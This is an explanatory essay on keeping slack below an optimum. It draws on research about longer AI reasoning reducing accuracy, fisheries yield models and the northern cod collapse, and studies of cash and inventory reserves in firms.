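Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer, which directly tests whether calculating less can help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a search for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. The researchers built five main tasks and added 15 related to safety. They counted a decline only if the confidence intervals did not overlap and either accuracy fell by more than 2 percent or a standard measure of prediction error rose by more than 0.05.

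Accuracy fell with longer reasoning on tasks the researchers had designed to reveal this problem, but it stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The results therefore show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does. On an earlier set of tasks, where larger models did worse than smaller ones, accuracy fell little with longer reasoning. Limiting a model's size may therefore protect against different failures than limiting its reasoning time.

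Better training can remove the decline in accuracy that comes with longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports tests of language models that answer questions about sound. The untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, results were erratic and longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5 percent.

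A strict cap on reasoning would have helped the untrained model but held back the better-trained one. When the researchers then added a penalty for needlessly long reasoning, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 77.1 percent, with only about 35 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning.

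## Observations of fisheries and firms that keep slack

A country that overfishes a cod stock may have to wait decades for the surviving fish to rebuild it, whereas AI researchers who optimise a model too hard can go back to an earlier copy. Fisheries are also one of the few fields where people have estimated the optimum, the margin they kept below it and the effects of exceeding it. Firms keep slack too, as cash, inventory and spare capacity, but nobody can calculate the best amount as precisely as for a fishery.

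### The largest sustainable catch

Fisheries scientists often start from a model by the biologist Milner Schaefer. Let B be the total weight of fish in the stock, K the weight it would reach without fishing, and r its growth rate when fish are scarce. The stock's yearly growth is

G(B) = rB(1 − B/K).

A small stock adds little because it has few fish to breed, and a full one adds little because food runs short. A catch is sustainable if it equals the growth, and growth is highest where its slope is zero:

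r − 2rB/K = 0, which gives B = K/2 and G = rK/4.

This highest growth is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). If K is 1 million tonnes and r is 0.4, the MSY is 100,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 500,000 tonnes.

Suppose the government fixes the catch at 100,000 tonnes a year, and a bad winter leaves the stock at 450,000. Growth is then 99,000 tonnes a year, so the stock shrinks, which lowers growth further. In the model, the stock takes 25 years to fall from 450,000 to 400,000 tonnes, but only 20 more to disappear. A government that waited for an obvious decline would have lost more than half of its time to act.

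If the fixed catch is instead a share c of the MSY, the stock holds steady where

B = (K/2) × (1 ± √(1 − c)).

The higher of these two values is stable. Below the lower one, the catch exceeds growth until no fish are left.

| Fixed catch, as a share of MSY | Stable stock, as a share of K | Tipping point, as a share of K | Sudden loss the stable stock can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | None |
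| 99% | 55% | 45% | 18% |
| 96% | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 91% | 65% | 35% | 46% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 67% |

Giving up 4 percent of the catch lets the stock lose up to a third of its fish and still recover. So little catch is lost because, near a smooth optimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimum.

It gives much less protection against a wrong estimate of the MSY. If the true maximum is 90,000 tonnes, a fixed catch of 96,000 exceeds growth at every stock size. Errors of that size are normal. In *The Development and Diversity of Reference Points*, a 1995 review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, John Caddy and Robin Mahon judged that managers would rarely get within 20 percent of the fishing effort that produces the MSY.

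Taking a fixed fraction of the stock is safer than taking a fixed tonnage. The best fraction in the model is r/2, or 20 percent a year in the example. After the bad winter, the fleet would catch 90,000 tonnes while the stock grew by 99,000, so the stock would recover without any slack. Taking 24 percent a year instead of 20 would reduce the long-run catch by only 4 percent. But the government has to estimate the stock every year. If its estimate is double the true stock, it will take 40 percent instead of 20, and at that rate the model stock dies out.

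Some slack also follows from ordinary profit-seeking, because fish are more expensive to catch when they are scarce. *Optimal fishing effort for commercial catfish (Clarias gariepinus) fishery*, a 2026 study of Lake Malawi, gives formulas for the most profitable stock and catch. If fishing stops being profitable once the stock falls to 30 percent of K, the most profitable stock is 65 percent of K and the most profitable catch is 91 percent of the MSY.

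Profit-seeking can also favour leaving no slack. Caddy and Mahon note that if a stock grows more slowly than money invested at, say, 10 percent a year, then under standard economic theory the most profitable choice is to catch every fish now and invest the proceeds. Slow-growing whales are an example. Roughgarden and Smith (1996), in *Why fisheries collapse and what to do about it*, compared managing a fishery by economic theory to balancing a marble on top of a dome, and recommended managing for ecological stability instead.

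### The collapse of the northern cod

Northern cod live in the waters off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. It fell through the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s, after Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast.

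Canadian managers usually aimed for a fishing rate called F0.1 rather than the largest possible catch. At that rate, a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much yield per young fish as it would in an unfished stock. The northern cod collapsed even though this policy included deliberate slack.

In the northern cod fishery, the slack was smaller than the error in the stock estimates. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes how optimistic assessments can lead governments to set catch limits too high, and how optimistic forecasts encourage the industry to build too many boats. The 1988 limit was 266,000 tonnes, according to a summary of news reports in Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026). In 1989 government scientists revised their estimates and found that the F0.1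 policy allowed only about 125,000 tonnes. The government set the limit at 235,000, although by then following the calculation would have meant more restraint. Ministers closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

Scientists still disagree about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. Some assessment biologists concluded at the time that more fish were dying of natural causes. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, pointed out that this conclusion depended on errors in the survey counts being independent. If a survey overcounts fish of every age in one year, the next accurate survey makes many fish appear to have died. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, looked for a shortage of young fish before the collapses of six Canadian cod stocks and found none. They would almost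 certainly have detected an overall drop of 20 percent. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, reviewed the research and named excessive fishing as the only significant cause.

In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model, by contrast, natural mortality rose so sharply around 1992 to 1994 that only about 8 percent of older fish would have survived a year even without fishing, compared with at least two thirds before. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991, and the water was extremely cold. If the model is right, lower catches would have left more cod going into those years but might not have prevented a collapse. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* also warns that not all the lessons people have drawn from the northern cod have been checked against the data.

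A rough calculation shows what slack could have been worth. Suppose the stock could have supported 100,000 tonnes a year. Giving up 4 percent for 32 years, the length of the closure, costs 128,000 tonnes, while catching nothing for 32 years costs 3.2 million. The slack is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a closure by more than 4 percentage points. But 4 percent would not have protected the cod from estimates as wrong as those of the 1980s. If protection had required giving up 30 percent of the catch, it would have had to lower the chance of closure by more than 30 points. (Small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years, so the real loss was somewhat less than total.)

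### The stock today

The commercial northern cod fishery reopened in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95 percent range of 423,000 to 696,000. It gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone". The department's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the commercial limit would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), a statement from a conservation charity, estimates that foreign fleets and recreational fishing bring the total above 65,000 tonnes.

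The government's scientists projected what different totals would do.

| Fish removed each year (tonnes) | Chance of a smaller stock in 2029 | Chance of the critical zone in 2029 | Chance of the healthy zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 3% | 68% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% | 60% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% | 53% |

A 5 percent chance of returning to the critical zone may be a reasonable risk to take to reopen the fishery. But the real risk could be higher, because the projections use average capelin numbers and don't account for how hard those numbers are to predict.

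Oceana Canada also accuses the government of overstating the recovery by moving its benchmarks. The government's assessment partly supports this. The healthy zone starts at 80 percent of the stock size that would produce the MSY, and scientists have repeatedly revised that size downwards. They acknowledge that the stock's status has therefore improved by more than the growth in fish can justify. They also left out fish-tagging data from 2020 onwards because it conflicted with their other data, and they don't yet know why it does. Managers who measure their margin from an estimated optimum can appear to gain slack just by lowering the estimate.

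Other Canadian cod stocks have done worse. The northern Gulf stock is still in the critical zone, with total removals capped at 500 tonnes a year. The spawning stock off southwestern Nova Scotia was down to 2,666 tonnes in 2025, which Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) puts at 24 percent of the threshold for the critical zone. Fagan (2026), in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*, reported that the stock off southern Newfoundland had reached a record low with no sign of recovery. These stocks show that a government can't count on even the partial recovery that northern cod made over more than 30 years.

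Northern cod is a famous case because it collapsed. Stocks that fleets fished just as hard without a collapse attract less attention, so the case can't show how often such fishing ends in collapse.

### From target to limit

Fisheries commissions widely used the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as a target in the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made it part of international law. Under the Convention, any part of the MSY that a coastal country left uncaught could count as a surplus, so a country that kept slack by catching less risked having to let other countries' fleets catch the rest.

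Caddy and Mahon explained why maximum sustainable yield (MSY) had worked badly as a target. Catches are high when boats start fishing an untouched stock, so fleets grow too large and their owners then resist cuts. In years with few young fish, catching the average MSY means fishing harder than the best rate. Overfishing also does more harm than underfishing, because an overfished stock has fewer age groups and depends more on an occasional good year for breeding. They concluded that managers should treat the MSY fishing rate as a limit.

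A working group at a UN conference took up the idea in 1994, drawing on FAO papers, according to IISD, a research institute that reported on the talks. The result was the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers stocks that migrate or straddle national boundaries. Its Annex II, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995), makes the MSY fishing rate "a minimum standard for limit reference points". States must keep the risk of exceeding a limit very low, but they only have to avoid exceeding a target on average. Article 5, in FAO's copy of the text, still requires them to keep stocks large enough to produce the MSY. The agreement therefore kept the MSY as a standard for stock size but treated the fishing rate that produces it as a limit rather than a target.

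How much slack managers should keep below a limit depends on how accurately they can control fishing. Caddy and Mahon illustrated this with a fishing rate limit of 0.6 and an accepted 10 percent risk of exceeding it. If errors follow a normal curve, managers should aim for about 0.48 when the standard deviation is 20 percent of the intended rate, and 0.40 when it is 40 percent. In the Schaefer model, these targets yield about 4 and 11 percent less than the MSY. Better data would let the fleet catch more fish at the same risk, so managers can partly replace slack with measurement.

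Pamela Mace, a New Zealand government scientist, argued in ICES's *The journey to set targets and limits in fisheries management* (2015) that limits can be more powerful than targets, because people often don't take it seriously when a fishery somewhat overshoots a target. She also noted that ICES, which advises governments on fisheries in the North Atlantic, had been returning to targets based on the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). By contrast, *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* describes the MSY as a source of limits and reports that scientists no longer generally regard it as a desirable catch rate.

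### Pretty good yield

In *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, Hilborn (2010) defined a pretty good yield as at least 80 percent of the maximum sustainable yield. He found that stocks generally provide it at between 20 and 50 percent of their unfished size, whatever the species' basic life history.

The yield curve is flat on both sides of its peak, so the result does not by itself favour caution. In the Schaefer model, a fleet can get 80 percent of the MSY with either 55 or 145 percent of the effort that produces the MSY. The lighter fishing leaves the stock at 72 percent of its unfished size, and the heavier fishing leaves it at 28 percent. Only the lighter fishing leaves a reserve, and it is also cheaper, but a minister who cares only about this year's jobs might still prefer the heavier fishing.

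Rainer Froese and colleagues proposed a rule that aims for a stock 30 percent larger than the one that produces the MSY and allows a catch of 91 percent of the MSY, the same combination as in the table of fixed catches. Catch limits fall steeply once the stock drops below the MSY level and reach zero at half that level. In their analysis, the rule could have prevented the collapse of North Sea herring in the 1970s. However, they knew about that collapse when they designed the rule, and a manager in 1970 would also have needed good stock estimates and a fleet that obeyed the limits.

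Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* describes a 2020 study by Hilborn and colleagues covering 882 fish populations. Of the fisheries that an earlier study had classed as overfished in 2009, 78 percent had improved. Mace credits targets and limits with helping to end overfishing and rebuild stocks.

Some of that improvement may be a statistical effect. The stocks with the lowest estimates include some that scientists had underestimated, and those tend to look better in the next assessment, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. The study also covers only assessed stocks, and countries that pay for assessments tend to manage their fisheries better in other ways. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of a buffer from the effects of closures, smaller fleets or warmer water. It also can't count the collapses that buffers prevented, because a stock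 that never collapsed may have been in no danger.

### Slack inside organisations

Richard Cyert and James March introduced the idea of organisational slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They defined it as the difference between a firm's resources and the payments it must make to keep its workers, shareholders and other participants from leaving. A firm that could keep its staff for $9 million but pays them $10 million has $1 million of slack. It can cut this extra pay in a bad year, so slack absorbs shocks. But Cyert and March did not think firms usually created slack deliberately. It builds up in good years because nobody knows exactly how little each group would accept.

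In 1996 Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tested how slack affects innovation in 264 departments of two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking managers how much their department's output would fall if it lost a tenth of its staff's time or a tenth of its budget. Departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. Nohria and Gulati argued that departments with too little slack lack the resources to experiment, while those with too much keep bad projects going. The causation could also run the other way, if companies give larger budgets to departments that innovate. The study didn't measure whether slack helps a company survive a disaster.

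Francis Daniel and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a 2004 meta-analysis and found that firms with more slack performed better financially on average. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Christina Carnes and colleagues linked this partly to firms with slack competing more actively. However, profitable firms accumulate cash, so high profits may have caused the slack.

Such studies can be biased against slack if they leave out firms that failed. Suppose that 100 lean firms earn 10 percent in a normal year and 100 firms with reserves earn 8 percent. A crisis then bankrupts 20 of the lean firms and five of the others. An analyst who looks only at the survivors' normal earnings will conclude that reserves lower returns by 2 percentage points. But if each bankruptcy wipes out the whole investment and the survivors earn their normal return, the lean group loses 12 percent and the group with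 reserves gains 2.6 percent.

### The shocks of 2008 and 2020

A sudden crisis offers a better test because researchers can measure reserves before it starts. Ran Duchin, Oguzhan Ozbas and Berk Sensoy studied the financial crisis that began in 2007. American firms with little cash or a lot of short-term debt cut their investment most when credit became scarce. The pattern held when the researchers used firms' finances from up to four years earlier, and it did not appear when they repeated the test with false crisis dates in the summers of 2003 to 2006. This makes it less likely that cash was merely a sign of good management. The effect weakened considerably from late 2008, when demand also fell, because cash can make up for a missing loan more easily than for a lack of customers.

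Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Kevin Rageth and René Stulz studied share prices at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Shares of firms with high financial flexibility, meaning plenty of cash and little debt, fell 9.7 percentage points less than those of inflexible firms in the same industry. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and the study did not measure how many firms survived. Governments and central banks also gave businesses massive support in 2020, which kept some firms without reserves in business and made slack look less valuable than it would have without that support.

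Evidence on spare stock and capacity is thinner. Kevin Hendricks, Vinod Singhal and Rong Zhang examined 307 announcements of supply-chain disruptions between 1987 and 1998 and found that share prices fell less at firms with more operational slack. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had its suppliers keep several months' stock of computer chips. During the pandemic, it went on making cars in early 2021 while competitors closed production lines, but by September it was cutting its planned output by 40 percent because the interruption had lasted longer than the stockpile could cover.

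None of these studies assigned reserves to firms at random. Firms choose how much to hold, and those that expect trouble hold more. If those firms do no better than the others, their reserves may still have kept them from doing much worse.

### When slack shelters waste

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers often use spare cash to benefit themselves at the expense of shareholders. Managers like to run large companies, so they may spend money on poor projects instead of returning it to shareholders. His main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring when it was no longer profitable, and bought businesses they knew little about, including a department-store chain. Jensen recommended more debt, because a company that owes interest has to pay its cash out.

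In 1999, Jarrad Harford found that cash-rich firms were more likely than others to try to buy other companies, and that these purchases lowered the buyers' own value. He estimated that cash-rich bidders destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held. The estimate covers only firms that made bids, so it overstates the cost for firms that kept their cash.

Seven cents may still be a good price for protection. Suppose an extra dollar of cash is worth 50 cents more than its face value to a firm that can't borrow during a crisis. Holding that dollar pays if the chance of needing it is above 7/50, or 14 percent. Jensen's remedy would remove this protection, since firms with a lot of short-term debt were among those that cut investment most in 2007. A board could instead keep the reserve and limit managers' freedom to spend it, for example by requiring shareholders to approve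 any large acquisition. Fisheries agreements use a similar safeguard when they fix in advance what a government must do if a stock falls below its limit. Such safeguards depend on enforcement. In 1989, ministers had a cautious target for northern cod and a calculation of how far to cut the catch to meet it, but they allowed nearly twice the calculated amount.
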